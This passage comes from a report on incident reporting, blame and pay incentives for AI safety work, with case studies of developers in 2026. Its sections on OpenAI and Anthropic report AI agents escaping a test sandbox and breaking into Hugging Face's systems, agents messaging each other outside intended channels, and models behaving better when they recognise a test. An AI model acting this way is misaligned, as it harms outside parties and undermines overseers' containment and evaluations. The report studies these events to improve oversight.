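2. NASA's analysts remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the pilot, who keeps it as proof of having reported.
3. The analysts look for hazards, warn the people who can fix them, and add the anonymous report to a public database.
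4. If the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can prove that the report was sent in time.

A pilot qualifies for immunity only if the violation was inadvertent and was the pilot's first in five years. The pilot must also normally report it within ten days. Immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence to fly, and NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes without removing the names.

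Pilots take part because reporting lowers their expected penalty. Suppose the FAA would discover one such mistake in ten without a report and suspend the pilot's licence for 30 days. A pilot who stays silent then faces an average suspension of three days. If the FAA could use the report as evidence, reporting would lead to the full 30 days, so a pilot who cared only about the penalty would never report. Under the system's rules, reporting carries no penalty and removes the risk of suspension.

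In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examined reporting in nine industries and called the Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The system has received over two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success to its protections for people who report, NASA's independence and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

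Protecting people who report near misses is of little use if their employers don't take part or see no benefit. NASA also runs a confidential near-miss system of the same design for American railroads, and it has done much worse. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is. A rise in reports of runway confusion might mean that confusion is more common or that more pilots are reporting it. The reports are useful for understanding how problems happen. A regulator that ranked airlines by how many reports their pilots filed would discourage reporting, which is the problem NASA's independence was meant to solve.

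### Reviews without blame

Software companies have a similar practice inside the firm. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes written incident reviews called postmortems. The team decides in advance which events require one, such as any loss of data, an outage longer than a certain time, or a failure that the monitoring missed. Because these criteria are fixed, writing a review is routine and doesn't imply that anybody is under suspicion.

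After an incident, the team records what happened, what the effects were, how people responded, what caused it and what would prevent a repeat. The review is blameless, so its writers assume everyone had good intentions and did what seemed right given what they knew. They may write that an engineer deleted the wrong database, but they also ask why the two databases had nearly identical names and why the system allowed the deletion without a warning. Senior engineers check whether the analysis is deep enough and the repairs have the right priority. The team then shares the review widely so others can learn from it.

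This approach gets more information than an inquiry into who was at fault, because the engineer who made the mistake usually knows most about it. But a team that expects every review to end in a fix may make changes after mere bad luck, as some of the AI agents in Nakayashiki's experiment did. Also, most of Google's outages are reversible, and assuming good intentions is harder to defend when an incident has seriously harmed outsiders, who may reasonably want to know whether somebody was reckless.

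### Honest error and recklessness

The psychologist James Reason published a test for this in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. It consists of a series of questions about the person who made the mistake:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or drugs? If so, the person is probably culpable, unless there was a medical reason.
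3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, clear, correct and workable, this was probably reckless. If it wasn't, much of the fault lies with whoever wrote or kept it.
4. Would a colleague with comparable training and experience have done the same in the same situation? If not, the person may have been negligent, unless the organisation had failed to train or select them properly.
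5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? If so, even an honest error may call for retraining or counselling.

Suppose a reviewer at an AI developer approves a model without running a required test. If the test takes three days and the reviewer's manager allowed only one, the procedure was unworkable, and the manager is more to blame than the reviewer. If the reviewer had time and skipped the test to leave early, the reviewer was reckless, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

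The fourth question, known as the substitution test, is whether comparable people would have made the same mistake. It is the most useful question for honest mistakes. If six in ten comparable reviewers would have misread the same ambiguous test result, and the company dismissed the one who did, the replacement would still have a 60% chance of misreading the next such result. The company should make the results clearer instead.

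To judge a reviewer's decision without hindsight bias, the company can give several colleagues the information the reviewer had, without telling them the outcome, and ask what they would do. But this test excuses bad habits that everyone shares, since each reviewer passes if all of them skip the same tedious check. A shared habit is a good reason not to single out one reviewer, but it doesn't excuse the managers who let it develop.

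### Responsibility without blame for reporting

Critics object that people become careless if they can escape punishment by filing a report. Immunity does remove part of the deterrent: a pilot who knows that filing a report will prevent a suspension has slightly less reason to double-check an altitude. Victims may also feel that nobody has answered for the harm.

One reply is to protect the report but not the reckless act. The aviation system does this by excluding deliberate violations and crimes, and its five-year condition stops a careless pilot from relying on immunity repeatedly. An employer can similarly promise not to use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, and still act on evidence of recklessness from other sources. Some reckless people will escape punishment because their own report was the only evidence, but most of them would have kept quiet and escaped anyway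 without the promise.

Wei and Heim note a consensus that people who report their own near misses should go unpunished because no harm occurred. That reason judges the decision by its result. A better reason is that punishment would keep the people who know what nearly went wrong from reporting it.

Another reply is to hold managers responsible for repairs. Suppose that 100 incidents occur each year and that protection raises the share reported from 50% to 80%, which gives the company 30 more reports. If a third of these lead to a repair that prevents one incident in the following year, protection prevents 10 incidents. Protection is then worthwhile unless it also makes staff careless enough to cause 10 more. If managers repair nothing, protection has no benefit to offset the carelessness, and the critics are right.

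Each report therefore needs a named manager who must fix the problem by a set date or explain in writing why it can wait. This moves responsibility to someone who can act on it. The board can then track the share of serious known faults that remain unrepaired after the deadline, which staff can't lower by not reporting new incidents. Managers could still lower it by classing faults as minor, so someone independent has to check the classification.

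### Whether reporting reduces harm

Showing that protection increases reporting is much easier than showing that it reduces accidents. Flying has become far safer since 1975, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, so nobody can credit the whole change to reporting. Wei and Heim cite evidence that the aviation reporting system revealed hazards that no other source had. This shows that people could learn from the system, but not how many accidents that learning prevented.

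Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that an airline's safety improved after near misses whose danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning. As well as collecting reports, somebody therefore has to recognise which harmless events could have ended badly.

Some of the clearest figures on whether mandatory reporting reduces harm come from American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Wei and Heim describe research by Aniket Kesari, which found that these laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

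The complaints came from consumers, so companies couldn't reduce them by staying silent. That makes a fall in complaints better evidence than a fall in the companies' own counts. But attorneys general can take companies to court, and the laws may have worked by making companies fear the consequences. The study therefore supports compulsory reporting by companies more than it supports immunity for individuals.

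Workplace studies give broader but less specific support. GAO reviewed 21 studies of safety culture, which includes open communication and training as well as reporting. In 16 of them, a good culture was associated with safer behaviour, fewer injuries or more reporting. Any one of these was enough for a study to count, so the total doesn't show how often better reporting led to less harm.

### Proposals for AI incidents

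Wei and Heim draw on these industries to advise on systems for AI. They think one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because a developer that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. Governments may need at least two:

| | Compulsory reports | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|
| Usual purpose | Holding companies responsible | Learning |
| Events | Serious harm | Near misses, hazards and smaller incidents |
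| Who reports | Companies | Staff, users, outside researchers and companies |
| Who receives them | Usually a regulator | Often a body that cannot punish |
| Identity of the reporter | Known to the recipient | Confidential or anonymous where people fear reprisals |

A compulsory system alone would miss most of what could be learned. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. For serious incidents, they suggest that developers could send a short report soon after discovery and add the results of their investigation later. The government would then get early warning, and the developer wouldn't have to guess at the cause.

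Lawmakers have so far concentrated on mandatory reporting. By November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. California's law, SB-53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state, and creates a hotline for the public. The EU's AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents to national regulators, but Wei and Heim consider its definition of an incident somewhat ambiguous. Companies can use such gaps, as the loophole for encrypted data shows.

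If the definition of an incident is too broad, officials may receive thousands of complaints about wrong answers and miss the one report about a dangerous capability. Overlapping reporting systems can also scatter the evidence. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate each other.

Developers may also fear that lawyers will use their reports against them. Some companies keep fewer records for this reason, which would undermine the dated decision records described earlier. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. A law could prevent courts from obtaining voluntary reports but still let victims use the underlying facts, such as test logs, so that developers could not hide an incident by reporting it.

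A voluntary system would also have to overcome developers' reluctance to help rivals. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report incidents and near misses to government, independent experts and each other. Only developers that contributed would receive the others' safety information. This would give companies a reason to join, but if one stayed out, its users could be exposed to a danger that its rivals already know how to prevent, so it would be safer to warn everyone about urgent hazards.

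Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but AI companies have hardly any unions. Close cooperation between developers and their regulator could also give the companies too much influence over the rules.

Anonymity may also be harder to provide. A report about a runway could come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A useful account of how a model got past a particular safeguard might identify both the company and the handful of people who worked on that safeguard. Removing names would not protect those people, so they would also need an enforceable promise that their employer will not punish them for reporting.

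## What AI developers are known to reward and punish

Outsiders know little about how AI developers assess and pay the people who work on safety. The public record consists mainly of one company's share prospectus, a few legal provisions and a series of events in 2026, most of them at OpenAI.

The evidence varies in strength. A claim is documented if it rests on a law, a company's own papers or a named person's statement, though the record of a statement proves only that somebody made it. A claim is reported if it rests on journalists' unnamed sources, and inferred if someone has concluded it from other facts.

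### Salaries and shares

Anthropic's executives have the best-documented pay. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* summarises the prospectus the company filed on 26 October 2026, before its shares began trading. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $17.96 million in 2025, about three-quarters of it in stock units (promises of future shares) and options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). Such awards usually vest over time, meaning the holder gradually earns the right to keep them.

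Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. The stock units he received in 2026 depend on his staying at the company and on its stock market listing, according to Financial Express, and neither condition concerns safety.

Anthropic's outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, so about three-quarters of their pay will move with the share price. Some of them sit on the committee that oversees executives' pay. The chair of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors and helps protect the company's mission, gets a fixed fee instead. The fixed fee fits Holmström and Milgrom's advice to pay a fixed amount for work that is hard to measure, although the company may have had other reasons for it.

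Ordinary employees also hold a great deal of stock. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* gives the paper value of all outstanding options as $98.2 billion in June 2026, about half of it unvested. The company had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, but the filing doesn't show how much each one holds, so nobody can work out a typical reviewer's stake from it. These totals also don't show how Anthropic decides whether a safety reviewer deserves a raise or a promotion.

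In June 2024, after an official review had criticised Microsoft's security, the company's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work. A board could write a similar rule for AI safety, but it would have to choose whether to reward good work or a year without incidents.

### What shares mean for someone who recommends delay

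Employees who own shares can gain from a delay, because shares also lose value after a disaster. One model in the release example has a 6% risk of an incident if released now and a 1% risk after a delay. If the delay lowered the share price by 1% and an incident lowered it by 30%, the delay would prevent an average fall of 0.05 × 30%, or 1.5%, so shareholders would gain overall. They would gain as long as an incident took more than 20% off the share price. Harm to outsiders counts in this calculation only as far as it affects the price, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Investors may not even penalise a company for a delay, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day in November when it announced one.

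Unvested shares affect reviewers differently, because employees who lose their jobs usually lose them. Suppose a reviewer holds $4 million in shares, half of them unvested, and the delay is worth a net 0.5% of the holding, or $20,000. If recommending the delay also raises the reviewer's chance of dismissal by 2 percentage points, the expected loss of unvested shares is $40,000. A reviewer who cared only about money would keep quiet, even though the delay would benefit the company, its shareholders and the public.

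Executives may have more protection. If Anthropic dismisses Rao without cause, his contract gives him 12 months' salary and some additional vesting. An executive with such terms has less to lose by giving unwelcome advice.

Limits on when employees can sell their shares affect which share price they care about. Certain Anthropic staff could transfer up to 10% of the shares covered by the restrictions from the first day of trading, and may transfer another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. Someone who plans to sell as soon as possible gains from a high price in the next few months. If a harm comes to light two years later, whoever owns the shares then takes the loss.

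Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to donate 80% of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that employees have votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. A pledge reduces the donor's personal gain from a high share price, but the donor may still want a high price so that the charity gets more.

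### Rules that bear on incentives

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter says they should promote a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for the staff who assess risks to reach unbiased conclusions, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns.

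The code doesn't prescribe any pay scheme. A company could argue that it meets the measure by paying reviewers a fixed salary or by giving them bonuses for finding faults. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

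The law also makes it harder for an employer to disguise retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the law protects only reports made to certain recipients, and outside evaluators are not among them, so an employee who took a concern only to an evaluator would probably have to rely on some other protection.

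On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia, and describes the accord as a promise to "self-police". President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but no court can enforce them. An auditor could still change incentives inside a company, because a reviewer whose advice managers ignored would know that someone else might read it.

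### OpenAI and the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's actions over the following months are the fullest public example of how a developer treats safety decisions and the people who make them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
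|---|---|---|
| 27 June | On-call staff advise that a test run need not stop | Documented in the company's report |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face | Documented by the company |
| End of July | OpenAI disbands its Preparedness team | Press report, which OpenAI disputes |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | Documented by the company |
| September | Security staff inspect three researchers' phones | Press report that quotes the researchers |
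| About 1 October | OpenAI dismisses the three researchers | Documented, but the reasons are in dispute |

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes one decision that looks poor in hindsight. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff investigated, traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and found that the AI agents taking it were passing messages to each other in a way nobody had intended. They advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI attributes the advice to the on-call staff without naming anyone.

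After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, repaired it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to the company, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the agents' message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. But the on-call staff had linked the June alert to the message board more than a week earlier, so at least part of the problem was that this information did not reach those leaders.

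The June advice may have been a bad decision or a reasonable one that turned out badly, depending on what the staff knew and what their instructions were. Under James Reason's substitution test, the question is whether other trained responders would have let the run continue. OpenAI says some early signals could have triggered a faster response, while acknowledging the benefit of hindsight. It also says such behaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. If nobody had told the staff when to stop a run, the advice is better evidence of a flaw in the procedure than of poor judgment by the staff.

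Most of the remedies in the report are changes to systems. OpenAI plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause or end a run. The new protocol covers both automatic alerts and problems that employees notice. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people on call don't respond quickly.

OpenAI adds that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own estimate of what would have happened, and it doesn't cover how the team would have responded to the alert.

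### The pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" and that the new safeguards would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. Experts had told *Fortune* that the computing used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

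OpenAI now also requires staff to pause a run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. In June, the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue and can cite the rule if they pause it, which makes pausing the easier choice to justify.

The rule will work only if managers accept many unnecessary pauses. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are real and staff can clear two-thirds of the false ones in time. They will pause 40 runs, and 30 of those pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. If managers hold these against them, staff will have a reason to clear alerts too easily, including some of the 10 real ones.

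The pauses were not simply a punishment for the incident. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. The company had also found that another model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles severe risks. Forlini reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

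OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It has a good reason to, since most of the document dates from 2023 and models are only now reaching its highest thresholds. But staff who see a company revise a rule just as it starts to cost money may rely less on the next one.

The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised concerns. These decisions show that people who argue for caution at OpenAI can win, even when caution is expensive, though they don't show whether winning helped or hurt anyone's pay or career.

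### The Preparedness team

The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies this, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety.

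Both accounts say that senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, but they disagree about whether a team still exists. Constantin notes that nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together, which is an inference from the new structure.

The change came soon after the July incident, but the timing is only weak evidence that it was a punishment. Who decides these specialists' pay and promotion matters more for their incentives. A specialist who depends on a manager with a launch to deliver has a stronger reason to play down a risk than one who depends on the head of safety. OpenAI says the subject leaders report to the head of safety.

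Several people responsible for safety and ethics left OpenAI around the same time. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) repeats a *Financial Times* report that they included Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist. Executives in charge of revenue and operations also left, so the departures are not a sign that the company was singling out safety staff.

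### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and led the company's work on safety transparency. After leaving in 2026, he criticised its culture in an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to People Matters, he wrote that OpenAI was moving from one launch to the next too quickly to take the care he thought necessary, and that new rules or laws would not be enough to fix this.

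He mainly criticized iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

Iterative deployment lets developers learn from results and gives them quick feedback, as regular scores did for forecasters in the tournament. Its supporters can add that nuclear engineers work with designs that change slowly, while an AI developer may not know what to plan for until people use the system. Robinson objects that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown. If he is right, quick feedback doesn't justify trial and error.

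In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down". The events of August and September support that, but they don't refute Robinson, since a company can stop in an emergency and still work too fast the rest of the time. Robinson is a named insider with direct experience, giving his opinion of the whole culture. Tom's Hardware reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found it almost impossible at the company's pace. This is testimony that OpenAI's priorities were hard to change, but it doesn't show that anyone punished him for trying.

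### Three dismissals in October

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the July incident. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to promise that people would still be able to monitor how their models reason.

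The dismissals followed an investigation into a leak. On 1 September, the news site *The Information* published a story about a new technique in Astra that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later, the company called all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

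OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking its rules on confidential information. It first said they had mishandled such information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described in public. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but did not publish the details.

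In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the story and say they acted within the company's norms at the time. They warn that "fear and unclear rules" will hold back safety work. They argue that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed.

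| | What the company objected to, by the researcher's account | The researcher's explanation | OpenAI's comment on that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its policies | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Too much contact with outside safety groups, and disappearing messages | He had permission, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The same comment about Signal |
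| Wang | Repeated access to an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one message by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

The inquiry centred on an outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, who was then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research. METR had hired him to help analyse the records of the July incident. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

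A central question is whether the rules were clear beforehand. OpenAI says they were. The researchers say that the investigation with METR had no precedent and that policies for it were still being developed while it was under way. Both could be right if the company had a clear general rule about secrets but no settled rule about what its appointed contact could tell an evaluator. Dated copies of the policies and any permissions could resolve much of this. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, and the researchers told the *Journal* they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

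In both versions, OpenAI punished the researchers for how they handled information, not for a safety decision that turned out badly. OpenAI says they broke a known rule, which would make this ordinary process accountability. The researchers say the company judged them by a standard it settled on afterwards, which would be unfair in much the same way as judging a decision with hindsight.

Some commentators go further. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risks, infers that OpenAI's stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person even though the company dismissed all three at once. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by supporters of whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI policed its safety staff more strictly than it policed itself. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated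 Press, 2026) quotes Balesni, who believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The evidence also fits a more ordinary explanation. In one leak inquiry, a company could easily find a different breach by each person it examined, and it might hold the meetings simultaneously so that nobody could warn the others. Wiblin's inference would be stronger if other staff had kept their jobs after doing the same things, but no such comparison is public.

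Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes an earlier case, in which OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. Both had worked on its team for controlling highly capable AI. It was also unclear what information they were supposed to have leaked. Two cases involving five people can't show that OpenAI treats safety researchers more harshly than other employees, because nobody outside the company knows how many others it has dismissed for leaks.

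### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

A dismissal can affect the people who remain even if it was justified. They know that three colleagues who talked to outside safety groups have lost their jobs, but not what else those colleagues may have done. Suppose an employee with $2 million in unvested shares thinks that an open conversation with an evaluator carries a 1% risk of dismissal. The conversation would cost the employee an expected $20,000 and bring no personal benefit, so the employee has a reason to say as little as possible. This defensive decision could follow from a false belief about the company as easily as from a true one.

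It is unknown whether OpenAI's staff have reacted this way. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. His account may well be accurate, but he has an interest in the dispute, and the colleagues are anonymous and may not be typical. OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day. An anonymous survey of the kind the EU code describes would be better evidence than either statement, especially if OpenAI had also run it before October.

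The company could also reduce the fear without discussing the three cases. Korbak and colleagues ask it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule would not help the people the company has already dismissed, but it would show others which conversations are safe.

OpenAI continued to pursue outside evaluation after the dismissals. In its statement of 9 October, it said it was finalising contracts with independent assessors. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI later announced a pilot in which staff from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

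### How Anthropic compares

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its past test runs and on 30 July announced the three break-ins mentioned earlier. OpenAI had traced its own incident only after Hugging Face announced the breach. Anthropic deserves some credit for searching, but by then it could tell from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for.

Anthropic responded similarly. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. This caution set back the company's work, as OpenAI's pauses did, but Anthropic didn't say in the post whether anyone's pay or career changed as a result.

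In October, thezvi inferred from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. A month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model. A prospectus is written for investors and must satisfy securities law, so it may be a poor guide to how a company will treat a recommendation to delay.

The two companies differ most clearly in what staff may tell outsiders. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access to its offices, tools and systems similar to what employees have. It said that its employees should share information with them, except for certain categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architecture. An employee who reads this knows before a conversation what to withhold, and can be open about everything else.

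The exception also shows why such a line is hard to draw. The dismissed researchers were worried about a new kind of architecture that could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An Anthropic employee with the same worry about a future model might find that the rule keeps the most important fact from METR.

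## A way to assess an AI safety team

A board can't judge its safety team by incidents alone, since it would need about 53 years without an incident to become 90% confident that the team is sound. It can learn more, and sooner, from graded decision records, forecasts, planted-fault tests, reports and repairs, and outside review. This combination is a proposal. Developers and outside researchers have tried several of the parts, but no one has published a test of the whole combination.

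### What goes wrong with a single measure

Companies tend to reward what they can count. Six counts are available for almost any safety team, and each can mislead in both directions.

| Measure | How a good team can look bad | How a weak team can look good |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | It is unlucky, or searches its logs more carefully | It has a clean year, as 94% of weak teams did in the earlier example |
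| Problems found | It reviews a model with few faults | It files many trivial problems |
| Tests passed | It writes hard tests | It writes easy tests |
| Launches delayed | It reviews models that are safe to release | It delays everything |
| Papers published | It spends its time on repairs | It picks subjects that are easy to publish |
| Procedures followed | It departs from a rule that no longer works | It completes every checklist without thinking |

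The number of incidents a company knows about depends on how hard it looks. An earlier search at Anthropic had found three break-ins. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January.

A count of problems found also leaves out how many there were to find. A team that finds 30 of the 60 faults in one model has a higher count than a team that finds 18 of the 20 in another, even though it missed half the faults and the other team missed only a tenth. Anthropic researchers advised caution about their estimates of how often models misbehaved in automated searches, because they had deliberately aimed the searches at interesting failures.

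Even a pass on a hard test can be misleading, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic called this a key challenge and said it relied mainly on monitoring how the model behaved when staff used it for real work.

Counting launches or delays rewards only one of the two decisions a reviewer can make. As the release example showed, reviewers become too reckless if launches are counted and too cautious if delays are. Papers can be valuable, but someone who spends a month repairing a safeguard may have nothing to publish, and describing the repair could help attackers.

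### Five components

Each component below covers something that the others miss, and each needs its own protection against gaming.

| Component | What it measures | How people could game it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded decision records | Judgement on releases and other large choices | Decide first and write the reasons to fit | A second person estimates the risk from the same logs |
| Forecasts of intermediate events | Knowledge of how models and safeguards behave | Choose easy questions, or influence the event | Someone else sets the same questions for everyone |
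| Planted-fault tests | Ability to find faults | Learn what the faults are, or call everything faulty | New faults each time, with clean items mixed in |
| Reports and repairs | Openness, and whether anything gets fixed | File trivial reports, or class serious faults as minor | Independent staff search a sample of logs and check the classes |
| Outside review | Whether the reasoning convinces someone with no stake in it | Pick a friendly reviewer, or limit what the reviewer sees | The board picks the reviewer and publishes the terms |

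Decision records cover the choices that matter most, but there are few of them and their grades are opinions. A company can score forecasts against facts, but the forecasts should be about events the forecaster can't control. Otherwise, a reviewer who predicted a fix would fail its retest could get a better score by doing a poor job on the fix.

The company should judge the team's reports and repairs by the share of known serious faults repaired on time. It should also test each repair on new variations of the original problem, because a team can train a model to stop misbehaving in the one situation that exposed the fault but leave the cause in place.

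The company can set a minimum for each of the five results and investigate when a team falls below one. It shouldn't add the results into one score, because excellent paperwork could then make up for unrepaired faults.

### Forty planted faults

In a planted-fault test, reviewers search for faults that others have deliberately inserted into models, test code, monitoring tools or the reports that reviewers rely on. Because the organisers know which faults were inserted, they can calculate the share that reviewers find, and they don't have to wait for an incident to do so.

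Suppose the organisers plant 40 faults. A sound team has a 90% chance of finding each one and a weak team has a 70% chance. With *n* faults and a chance *p* of finding each, the average score is *np* and the standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

| | Chance of finding each fault | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound team | 90% | 36 | 1.9 |
| Weak team | 70% | 28 | 2.9 |

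The two teams' average scores are 8 points apart. The difference between their scores on one exercise has a standard deviation of √(3.6 + 8.4), or about 3.5, so the averages are 2.3 standard deviations apart. The weak team would match or beat the sound one less than 2% of the time.

A score of exactly 36 is about 105 times as likely from the sound team as from the weak one. An observer who started at 50:50 would become 99% confident that a team with this score was sound. About 112 clean years would provide equally strong evidence.

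A team could find all 40 faults by calling every item faulty, so the organisers must also include items with no planted fault and count the false alarms. They should check each apparent false alarm before counting it, because a team that reports an unplanted fault may have found a real one.

The calculation assumes that the faults are independent, meaning a team that finds one is no more likely to find another. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) shows why this matters. A language model searched 24 flawed medical prediction models three times each and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 searches. The three searches of each model always agreed, so there were only 24 independent results, and the true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 80% to 99%.

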